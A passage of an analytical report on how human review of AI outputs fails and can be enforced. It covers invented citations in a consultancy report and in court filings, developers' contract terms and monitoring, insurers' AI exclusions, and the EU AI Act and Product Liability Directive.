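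The contract price could have covered a check of every reference. If the report had 150 references and each took 15 minutes to look up, the work would have taken about 38 hours. At an assumed A$300 an hour, that is about A$11,000, or less than 3 per cent of the contract. A team that had already spent its budget might still have struggled to justify those hours.

Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment and supplied a corrected report. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". According to a newspaper article reproduced in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes were deleted.

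The refund returned part of the fee for substandard work. It did not pay Rudge for finding the errors or compensate the scholars whose names appeared on works they never wrote. It also would not have covered any losses to jobseekers if officials had acted on the misstated law. Australian senator Barbara Pocock called for a full refund, but that would still have been limited to the fee, however much harm the report did.

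Deloitte had to pay only because an outsider who knew the field read the report. Many consultancy reports go only to the client, so a firm may expect that nobody will check the footnotes.

### Invented citations in court

Opposing lawyers usually read court filings closely because they benefit from finding mistakes. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly citations to cases that don't exist. By October 2026 it listed 2,203 matters worldwide, 1,264 of them from 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

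Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It therefore leaves out false citations that nobody noticed. Some decisions in the database ended in a warning rather than a sanction.

On 12 October, the legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 American entries. In 885 of them, the person at fault had no lawyer. Another 587 involved lawyers, and only these are evidence of whether professionals check their work.

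In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them poor access to federal cases, according to Charlotin. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court asked for copies, they submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also written. A better subscription might have prevented the false citations but not the lawyers' later defense of them, which was the main reason the judge fined them and their firm $5,000 in June 2023.

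### Small firms and large firms

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford looked up the size of each firm in 114 American cases involving lawyers, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 50 per cent were sole practitioners and another 40 per cent were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers.

That 90 per cent is weak evidence about resources by itself, because most lawyers in private practice work in small offices. The State Bar of California's *Where Do California Attorneys Work?* (2019) and NORC's *Massachusetts Lawyer Census* give a rough idea of how many. The table leaves out the two government offices in Pfefferkorn's sample. The California column covers only lawyers in private practice, while the Massachusetts column may include some in other organisations.

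| Size of practice | Firms in Pfefferkorn's cases | California lawyers, 2019 | Massachusetts lawyers, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 51% | 36% | 27% |
| 2 to 100 lawyers | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 6% | 20% | 21% |

Sole practitioners appear more often than expected from their numbers, and large firms much less often. Per lawyer, the rate among sole practitioners was about five times the rate at large firms if the country resembles California, and seven times if it resembles Massachusetts.

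The number of filings would be a better basis for comparison than the number of lawyers. Many lawyers at large firms negotiate deals and never go to court, and those who litigate share the work on each brief. If large firms produce a quarter as many filings per lawyer as sole practitioners, the gap shrinks to less than a factor of two. Small practices may also use AI more, or use cheaper tools.

How a lawyer charges may matter as much as the size of the firm. A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge the client for checking citations, but one who works for a fixed fee or a share of the winnings is not paid extra for that time. Plaintiffs' lawyers, who often work for a share, were at fault in 64 of Pfefferkorn's cases, and defendants' lawyers in 35. Fee pressure could explain the difference, but Pfefferkorn did not record how the lawyers charged, and plaintiffs' firms may simply be smaller.

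### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

The Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell charges more than $2,000 an hour, according to *AI will hallucinate* (Letts). On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, an opposing firm, found false citations in the motion. Nine days after the filing, Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich apologised to the judge (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*).

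The firm's manual told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything" and required them to check every AI-generated citation independently before sending work to a court or client. The firm also required two training modules and tracked who had completed them, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026). Dietderich wrote that lawyers had not followed the AI rules for this motion. The firm's ordinary citation review, a separate safeguard that predates AI, also failed to catch the errors.

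Above the Law counted roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related documents. Some fixed clerical errors unrelated to AI, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. The firm filed a corrected motion and rechecked its other filings in the case. Press accounts of the apology mention no sanction by the judge.

Weak supervision is a plausible explanation for this failure. The firm tracked whether lawyers finished their training but evidently had no equally reliable way to see whether they opened each cited case. Deloitte's trained team had the same problem. A shortage of money can't explain the failure. The emergency may have left little time, but a firm of this size could have assigned another lawyer to look up the cases.

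After his law clerk used AI to draft a filing, one Texas lawyer began requiring his staff to give him a printout of every cited case with the relevant passage marked, according to 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. The printouts take time to prepare, but he can see at a glance if one is missing.

### Deadlines, overconfidence and delegation

404 Media collected the explanations lawyers gave courts. A lawyer in Indiana had three days to file a brief, asked a paralegal to draft it and said he had no time to check the draft carefully. In Michigan, lawyers lost their internet connection shortly before a midnight deadline and made mistakes in their usual checks. A Florida lawyer working without a fee paid a freelance paralegal himself, then filed the draft without looking up the cases.

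These accounts support the idea that shortages of time and staff weaken review. But they are also excuses offered to a judge, and a lawyer has reason to blame a tight deadline rather than admit to indifference. According to 404 Media, lawyers most often blamed their assistants. Delegation can be a way to save money, but a lawyer who delegates the drafting can still look up the citations.

In other cases, more time might not have helped. A lawyer in Louisiana did check her citations, but with a Westlaw tool that she had not realised used AI. Another lawyer ignored a warning from the research service Lexis to double-check the citations its AI supplied. He said he had never had a problem with the tool before. The developer had assumed that users would check, but a run of good results had apparently persuaded this lawyer not to, which is typical of automation bias.

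As the cases have multiplied, courts have become less willing to accept ignorance of AI's risks as an excuse. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a ruling that year in which a judge said that not knowing the risks was no longer acceptable, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

Improvements in AI did not justify dropping the check either. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting tasks. The share of invented citations fell from around 25 per cent in GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 per cent in a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 per cent in GPT-5.1. At GPT-5.1's rate, a brief with 20 citations would have a 74 per cent chance of containing at least one fake, if errors are independent. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so current models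 may do better.

Overconfidence and poor supervision seem to explain the failures at rich firms. Time pressure is probably a further cause in small practices, where there may be no colleague to read the brief. Small practices may also lack the databases they need to check citations. Liu and colleagues found that even good software struggled to verify some citations without access to commercial legal databases.

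### Whether sanctions have slowed new cases

Vaquill's counts of American cases involving lawyers rose every year:

| Year | Cases involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

The daily rate in 2026 was 2.2 times that of 2025, although courts had been fining lawyers for more than three years.

Most of the financial penalties are small. Only 158 of the 587 cases had a dollar figure, which could include the other side's legal fees. The median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. If a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour needs ten minutes to check each of 20 citations, checking a brief costs $1,000. If an unchecked brief has the 74 per cent chance of containing a fake citation, courts catch half of the faulty briefs, and they order payment as often as in Vaquill's data, the average payment would have to be about $10,000 before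 the expected penalty exceeded the cost of checking.

Professional sanctions can harm a lawyer much more than a fine. Vaquill found them in 116 of the 587 cases. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* from practising before it for six months and ordered each to pay $2,500. In California, a lawyer sanctioned more than $1,000 by a court in such a case must report the sanction to the State Bar, according to Daily Journal's *When AI gets lawyers in trouble, sanctions and State Bar discipline loom*. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case because of false citations and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who found them.

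Courts often punish lawyers for how they respond once an AI error is found in their work. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases and found that serious consequences were much rarer for lawyers who promptly admitted the mistake. This leniency protects clients and courts by encouraging lawyers to correct the record, but it also makes skipping the check less risky for lawyers who would promptly admit a mistake.

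Liu and colleagues take the growth in cases as evidence against the prediction that sanctions would solve the problem by making lawyers more careful. Sanctions clearly haven't stopped the problem, but may have slowed its growth. If lawyers wrote twice as many briefs with AI in 2026 as in 2025, the 2.2-fold increase would mean that the share with detected fakes had barely changed. Opponents and judges have probably also become better at spotting fakes, and a decision can come months after the filing.

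Some states have responded by making the duty to check more explicit. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* describes similar proposals in California and Texas. A lawyer can sign a statement that the citations have been verified without looking anything up, just as Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers could finish their training and then ignore it.

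Courts could learn more by checking a random sample of each year's filings, including those nobody challenged. Software could screen the citations first. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a GPT-5 agent with search tools caught 84 per cent of planted citation errors but, judging by its other scores, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. About a quarter of the citations in the test had planted errors. The proportion in real filings is probably far lower, so a larger share of the warnings would be false, and somebody would still have to look up each flagged citation.

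## Contracts and insurance: making a safeguard a condition

A court can fine or suspend a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations, but a developer whose customer stops reviewing outputs can rely only on their contract. The developer can use it to penalize customers who drop the safeguard or to reward those who keep it, for example with legal protection. Either way, someone has to find out whether the customer kept it.

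### What a developer can do to a customer

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are the standard contract for businesses that build on Claude. They leave the customer to judge when Claude's outputs need human review, but they also make the usage policy part of the contract. That policy requires review of high-risk recommendations, so a customer that skips a required review breaches the contract.

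| Response | What Anthropic's terms and policy allow | What it would cost or bring Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | On suspicion of a violation | Costs almost nothing |
| Request for information | Customer must cooperate with reasonable requests | Staff time and some goodwill |
| Suspension | On a reasonable belief that the customer is violating the policy | Loses fees while it lasts |
| Termination | For any reason, with 30 days' notice | Loses the customer |
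| Damages | Up to the customer's last 12 months of fees | Little, because others suffer the harm |
| Indemnity from the customer | No cap, for outsiders' claims over prohibited uses | Protects Anthropic if somebody sues it |

Anthropic has lowered the standard of evidence it says it needs before acting on a violation. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) covered violations that the company "discovered". By September 2025 the word was "learn", and Rijo points out that since November 2026 Anthropic has needed only to "suspect" a violation. The change matters for human review because a developer will rarely know for certain that nobody read an output.

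A claim for damages would be nearly worthless to Anthropic. If a health insurer denies care without the required review, the patient suffers most of the harm. Anthropic would mainly suffer harm to its reputation, and the terms exclude damages for lost goodwill.

The indemnity, a contractual promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims, is stronger. If a patient sued Anthropic over a use that violated the policy, the customer would have to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. This gives the customer a reason to comply, but only to the extent that patients would sue Anthropic instead of the customer, and that the customer could pay. A start-up with only $50,000 has little more to lose from a $5 million judgment than from a $50,000 one.

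### What monitoring can reveal

Developers can detect very rare violations if they appear in the text. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found requests that broke the company's election rules in about 0.002 per cent of them, or around five conversations.

Anthropic can't tell from the text Claude processes whether a person reviewed the output. If Claude recommends that a health insurer deny a claim, a nurse may spend ten minutes on the patient's records, or the insurer's software may send the denial letter without anyone reading it. Anthropic's computers process the same text in both cases. Anthropic also exempts internal drafting and analysis that isn't the final recommendation, so a customer suspected of skipping the review can say that its staff used the output only as a draft.

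Some products, though, leave no room for a reviewer, and a developer can see that. On OpenAI's forum, the maker of a medical app asked about a clause that required review by a qualified professional (*API usage policy*). The app, which answered users in a chat window as an "expert longevity doctor", was becoming popular, and its maker wanted to earn money from it. Having a doctor read each reply would ruin a live chat product, so the app's instructions to the model would be fairly good evidence of a breach.

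Restrictions on use are also easier to police than requirements for human review. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) tells users not to automate investment trades, and not to automate decisions on matters such as credit or insurance without human involvement. OpenAI can see when its agent places a trade, but not whether a loan officer thought about the agent's advice.

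A developer could learn more by asking the deployer, as Anthropic's terms allow. If a health insurer sends 20,000 claims a day and says it has 50 reviewers working seven hours each, the reviewers have at most 63 seconds per claim. This doesn't show that anybody reads carefully, and the insurer might lie about its staff, but the calculation would have exposed a practice like Cigna's 1.2-second reviews without a leak.

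Asking is harder when another company stands between the developer and the deployer. A hospital often gets its language model inside a software supplier's product, and the supplier is the developer's customer. Since 20 November, companies have needed OpenAI's approval to pass on direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Building a model into the supplier's own app, the usual arrangement in hospitals, doesn't by itself trigger the rule.

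### Whether developers act on it

Developers enforce their policies. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users in the second half of 2025 and reversed 1,700 bans, but those totals cover every kind of violation. No developer is publicly known to have suspended or dropped a deployer for skipping human review. Some may have sent private warnings, which neither side would have much reason to announce.

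A developer usually has little to gain from dropping a customer that doesn't carry out reviews. Suppose the customer brings in $1 million of profit a year, and its lack of reviews creates a 2 per cent annual chance of a scandal that would cost the developer $20 million. The expected cost of keeping the customer is $400,000 a year, which is less than the profit, so dropping it would lose money. The customer could also move to a competitor, which would leave the people affected by its decisions no safer.

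The review clause may be useful to the developer even if nobody follows it. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, from the law firm Baker Donelson, reads OpenAI's 2025 clause on licensed professionals as essentially an attempt to limit liability for outputs. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* similarly describe such terms as a way to move responsibility to users. A clause can do that without enforcement, and inspections might even make the developer's position worse if it learned of a breach and kept taking the customer's money.

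Developers have sometimes put their terms ahead of revenue. In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding product that SpaceX had acquired. It explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since SpaceX owns xAI, a competitor. It didn't need to monitor anything, because its contract with Cursor allowed cancellation after a change of ownership, which was public knowledge.

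Holding to a restriction can also harm a developer's business when the customer is powerful. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026 after the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). But those bans covered whole categories of use, and a company may be willing to lose a contract over them. A developer seems unlikely to fight as hard over how many minutes a claims reviewer spends on a file.

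### Copyright promises that depend on safety features

Microsoft found a way to make customers keep certain safeguards without watching them. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, it defends business customers if somebody claims that an AI output infringes intellectual property. Where customers can change the safety settings, they get this protection only if they meet the conditions in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. For an application that generates text with the Azure OpenAI Service, a customer must:

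- include a standing instruction to the model to avoid copyright infringement
- switch on the filter that blocks known protected text, and another that blocks attempts to trick the model
- test the application for copied material and deal with any significant copying
- keep the test report and give it to Microsoft if a claim arises.

Customers generally have six months to adopt new requirements, and the latest one listed took effect in May 2024. A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it must show that it complied.

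This design removes both weaknesses of ordinary enforcement. Microsoft can check only the customer that makes a claim instead of inspecting thousands, and it has an incentive to find a breach because it then doesn't have to pay. An analyst quoted by Directions on Microsoft (2023) warned that the conditions might therefore act as a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for Microsoft. The detailed list of conditions partly reduces that risk, because customers can tell in advance what they have to do.

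OpenAI's version is vaguer. Under its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, business customers lose the indemnity if they or their users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" a relevant citation, filtering or safety feature. They also lose it if the output "was modified". Read literally, that second condition could remove the protection for an AI draft that an editor has corrected but keep it for one published unread. Anthropic's terms are better on this point, because they withdraw its indemnity only to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's change.

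There are no public figures on how many customers keep filters on because of these promises. The case for the promises rests on the incentive they create, which looks strong because leaving a filter on costs the customer little and a copyright suit can be very expensive.

### Why the same method is harder for human review

The copyright promises protect customers against intellectual property claims. They pay nothing if a patient takes the wrong dose because nobody checked a recommendation.

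They don't depend on human review either. In a 2024 version of its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, Microsoft told customers to "implement meaningful human oversight" where appropriate, but it didn't make oversight a condition of copyright protection. A customer could dismiss all its reviewers and still meet every condition, though it could lose the protection by switching off a filter.

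One reason is that software can record whether a filter is on or off. A log can also record that a doctor had a file open for five minutes or edited a draft, but not whether she was paying attention. Some of the doctors in Biro's study edited faulty drafts and left the errors in.

The other reason is money. In the first section's hypothetical example, the deployer bore a fifth of the $50 expected harm per output. It preferred a quick glance, which caught a quarter of the errors, to a careful review, which caught half. Suppose the developer offers to cover the deployer's remaining losses if the deployer reviews carefully.

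| Per output | Glance, no indemnity | Careful review, no indemnity | Careful review with indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | $2.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Deployer's remaining losses | $7.50 | $5.00 | $0 |
| Developer's payments | $0 | $0 | $5.00 |
| Total for the deployer | $9.50 | $11.00 | $6.00 |
| Total for both companies | $9.50 | $11.00 | $11.00 |

The indemnity would persuade the deployer to review carefully. But it saves the deployer only $3.50 per output compared with a glance, so the deployer would pay no more than that, while the developer would need at least $5. They can't agree on a price because careful review mainly protects outsiders, who aren't part of the bargain. If the deployer could get away with pretending to review, the deal would be even worse, because the developer would then pay $10 per output.

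Copyright is different because the copyright owner may sue both the developer and the deployer, and the two companies together bear most of the loss. A similar promise for human review would become realistic if the law raised their combined share of the harm above 32 per cent, the point at which careful review becomes a better choice for them than a glance in this example.

### What deployers get from the developer

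A deployer that reviews everything carefully still gets little protection if it misses an error. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and doesn't promise that outputs are accurate. Apart from its indemnity, it caps its liability at 12 months of fees, a common limit among AI suppliers. A clinic that paid $20,000 a year and settled with an injured patient for $1 million could recover at most 2 per cent of the settlement from Anthropic, and would probably recover nothing.

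OpenAI says in its service terms that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In the same document, it tells users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to "always verify" its output and not to rely on it primarily or solely. Users of OpenAI's personal agents must provide oversight "appropriate to the task".

Such disclaimers help in one way, because a deployer that can't pass its losses back to the developer has more reason to check. But they also give the developer less reason to make checking quick, for example by showing a doctor which lines of the chart support a recommendation.

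Anthropic can request information about a customer's use, but its main terms give the customer no matching right to inspect how Anthropic tested the model. Customers may also have little time to react when a model changes. A 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement gave them five business days to decide whether to leave after notice of an update that materially reduced functionality. By comparison, Stanford's audit of two models took at least eight months.

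Large customers can negotiate their terms. OpenAI says it typically relies on custom contracts with big partners, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for some government customers. But a small clinic accepts the standard terms online. Independent hospitals, which reported less testing of their predictive models than hospitals in larger systems, are probably also the least able to demand test results from a supplier.

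### Insurers are excluding generative AI

Liability insurers could in principle require the safeguards that developers don't. An insurer that pays for a deployer's mistakes loses money when reviewers miss errors, and its income doesn't depend on selling the model. So far, though, insurers have mostly moved towards excluding AI from coverage entirely.

Older liability policies often cover AI by default because they don't mention it. The law firm Fenwick writes that insurers are now replacing this silence with explicit cover or, more commonly, exclusions. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

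- The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) from a general liability policy.
- A narrower one removes only personal and advertising injury.
- The last removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and completed work.

The narrower form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes coverage for any such injury "arising out of" generative AI, even if a person checked the output. Its definition of generative AI, quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses". Lawyers could argue about whether a bare risk score from a hospital's predictive model is a "response".

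Claims over professional mistakes usually fall under a different policy, errors and omissions insurance. The insurer Berkley introduced what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for this and other types of policy. The exclusion applies even to claims about the customer's AI procedures or its failure to notice AI-made content from someone else. A consultancy insured on those terms gets no extra cover by checking its references carefully.

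In July 2026 nobody knew how many insurers had adopted the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected rapid adoption in most types of policy. She thought some insurers would hold back because broad exclusions make a policy less attractive, and that others might cover AI for an extra premium.

Insurance exclusions could strengthen human review. A deployer without insurance pays for its own mistakes, so it saves more money each time a reviewer catches an error. Full insurance weakens this incentive unless the insurer charges careless customers more. But an uninsured deployer may be too small to compensate a person it injures, in which case the victim bears the loss.

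Insurance Journal mentions no insurer that verifies human review. An insurer could ask about it on the application form and refuse to pay if the answer was false. Like Microsoft, it would have to investigate only the customers who made claims. It could also plant errors once a year and base the premium on how many the reviewers caught.

However, insurers may not yet know how much review reduces their losses. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978 per cent from 2021 to 2025. Only about a tenth involved personal injury, a category that includes privacy violations, so there can't be many cases of physical harm to base premiums on. Insurers also pay only for harm that leads to a claim. Very few patients appeal when a health insurer denies them care, and an insurer covering that company would have little reason to worry about the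 patients who don't.

### A sample set of clauses

A contract can require much more than "meaningful" review. The clauses below are for a health insurer that uses a model to recommend whether to approve care. The numbers are illustrative.

| Subject | Clause |
|---|---|
| Review time | Before any denial takes effect, a licensed clinician with power to overrule the model reads the patient's record. The median review lasts at least five minutes. No clinician decides more than 60 cases a day. |
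| Sample size | Each month an outside auditor plants 100 wrong recommendations among the real cases and withdraws them before they take effect. Reviewers must catch at least 70. Each quarter the auditor re-examines 300 denials chosen at random. |
| Logs | The health insurer records who reviewed each case, which documents they opened, how long they took and what they changed. It keeps these records for three years. |
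| Reporting | Each month the health insurer sends the developer its number of cases, reviewer hours, overruled recommendations and planted errors caught. It gives 30 days' notice before cutting reviewer hours per case by more than a tenth. |
| Consequences | After one failed month, the health insurer has 30 days to add reviewers or send fewer cases. After two in a row, the developer limits the model to recommending approvals until reviewers pass again. For every year without a failure, the developer refunds a tenth of the fees. |
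| Relaxation | If the auditor finds no wrongful denial in four quarterly samples in a row, the minimum median falls to three minutes. The planted errors continue. |

The planted errors are the main check, because a clinician can satisfy the time rule by leaving a file open during lunch. A team that catches 80 per cent of errors would fail the monthly test by chance less than once in a hundred months. A team that catches 60 per cent would pass about one month in 40, and one that missed as many as Biro's doctors would almost never pass. The planted cases would take a little over eight hours of clinicians' time a month.

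The relaxation clause uses the same arithmetic as Utah's pilots. Four samples in which the auditor finds no wrongful denials would cover 1,200 denials in total. If the auditor misses nothing, that would put the rate of wrongful denials below about 0.25 per cent.

After two failures, the developer does not have to decide whether to punish a paying customer. Allowing only approvals also does less damage than a suspension, since patients with straightforward requests still get quick answers.

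It is hard to get anyone to sign a contract with these clauses. At the $12.50 assumed for a five-minute review in Utah, reviewing 100,000 denials a year would cost $1.25 million, whereas a tenth of a $2 million contract is $200,000. A health insurer that now spends seconds on each denial would do better with a developer that asks only for "human review", unless a regulator or the employers who buy its health plans insisted on stricter clauses like these.

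## European law: duties on deployers and liability of producers

EU law will soon require some of what those clauses demand. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, organisations that use high-risk AI systems will need competent people to oversee them. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, makes developers liable when defective software injures someone, even if a deployer's carelessness contributed.

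### How the AI Act divides the work

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act because of its purpose or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III lists the purposes, which include choosing job applicants, scoring borrowers and sorting emergency patients. Annex I lists the EU safety laws that cover the regulated products, including those on medical devices. Most coding agents and tools for drafting legal briefs fall under neither annex.

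The Act calls the developer a "provider". *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, so a provider that relies on human review must say so there.

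The deployer's main duties are in the European Commission's online text of *Article 26*. A deployer must:

- use the system according to the instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system as the instructions describe, and report serious incidents
- suspend use and alert the authorities if following the instructions may itself create a risk
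- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

Article 26 doesn't expressly require a deployer to tell the provider that it has cut its reviewers. A provider could therefore receive every required incident report and still not know that its assumption about review was no longer true.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. A hospital that used a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to see first would probably become a provider, and would have to design the oversight itself. The original developer must then supply documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer whose terms disclaim medical use, as OpenAI's do, might try to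 rely on that exception.

### When the duties start, and what a breach costs

No deployer has to comply with Article 26 yet. Its duties were due to start in August 2026 for the purposes in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. They now start on 2 December 2027 for those purposes, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, a year later than planned.

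According to the regulation's preamble, missing technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more expensive than expected. Only one of the standards, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that it keeps up to date. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Supporters of strong duties on deployers might find that assessment reassuring, since the regulation did not change the wording of Article 26.

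Older systems are a larger gap. If a provider first sold a system before the relevant start date, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The preamble extends this exemption to new copies of the same model. In 2031, a private hospital could therefore buy a diagnostic system that first went on sale in 2027 and have none of the duties in Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption matters less for software that changes often, but it gives developers a reason to leave an old design alone, even where a redesign would make review easier.

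A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the compliance website Agent Liability EU. For small and medium-sized companies, and since July for somewhat larger ones, the limit is the lower of the two. A clinic with a turnover of €4 million could therefore be fined at most €120,000. If dropping a reviewer saved it €60,000 a year, even the maximum fine would outweigh the saving only if the clinic had a more than 50 per cent chance of being fined each year. Each member state decides how far to fine public bodies, which include many European hospitals.

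National authorities will enforce these duties against most deployers. The EU's AI Office can enforce them against a deployer only if that deployer also provides the system or belongs to the same corporate group as the provider.

A weaker duty, concerning staff "AI literacy", has applied to providers and deployers of any AI system since February 2025. They originally had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but since July 2026 they have only had to "support the development" of it, and under the amended text they needn't guarantee any particular level. The preamble cites the burden on smaller companies. Article 26's separate requirement of competent, trained reviewers for high-risk systems remains.

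### Whether nominal review would comply

Article 26 gives more detail about who the reviewer should be than about how they should review cases. It sets no minimum time per case, maximum caseload or share of errors that reviewers must catch. Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of camera footage, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for police and border control, and doesn't specify how carefully the two people should check.

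Article 26 also preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. A hospital could argue that this lets it decide its own staffing levels. An authority could reply that the hospital may choose how to carry out the measures but must still carry them out, and that "necessary support" must include enough time, since even a trained doctor with full authority can't review a file in two seconds. The authority's reading seems better, at least for review as quick as Cigna's. It would be much harder to apply to a doctor who spends a minute on a file that needs five.

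A developer could settle much of this through its instructions. If the instructions for a triage system required a nurse to read each patient's notes, or the hospital to plant test errors every quarter, a hospital that ignored them would risk a fine, and the developer wouldn't have to punish its own customer. But demanding instructions, like strict contracts, may reduce its sales.

Inspectors may also struggle to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional methods can't easily assess whether oversight is effective, including whether reviewers remain aware of automation bias. A training certificate doesn't show whether a reviewer still has that awareness on the job. The logs might help if they show how long a reviewer spent on each case, but planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them would help more.

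Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for reducing automation bias as asymmetric. The provider must enable reviewers to remain aware of the bias, but Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, never mentions it. Yet the deployer sets reviewers' quotas and shifts, and an on-screen warning will do little for a reviewer on her three-hundredth case of the day.

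Official guidance could fill some of these gaps. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, wrote in May that guidance on complying with the duties would follow. The July amendments also require the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, and member states must take those guidelines into account in their rules on penalties. If the guidelines recommended measuring how many errors reviewers catch, a deployer that had never measured this would find it harder to defend its review as effective.

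### What the Product Liability Directive changes

The AI Act lets authorities fine a deployer, but a fine doesn't compensate an injured patient. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers compensation. It replaces a 1985 law and expressly counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer, here the developer, was careless.

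The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected by one day in May. The 1985 law still governs earlier products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and may not give victims more or less protection than it does unless it allows them to. One exception that matters for AI concerns a defence developers can normally use to escape liability, which is to prove that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A member state may remove that defence.

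**Damage (Article 6).** The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work at all. It would cover a patient injured by a wrong dose, but not a company whose coding agent deletes its business database, a client who pays for a report with invented references, or a patient who loses only money from an insurance denial.

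**Defect (Article 7).** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, the needs of the intended users and the product's "reasonably foreseeable use". If a product exists to prevent harm, as a sepsis alarm does, courts must also consider any failure to prevent it. One missed case counts against the alarm but doesn't automatically make it defective.

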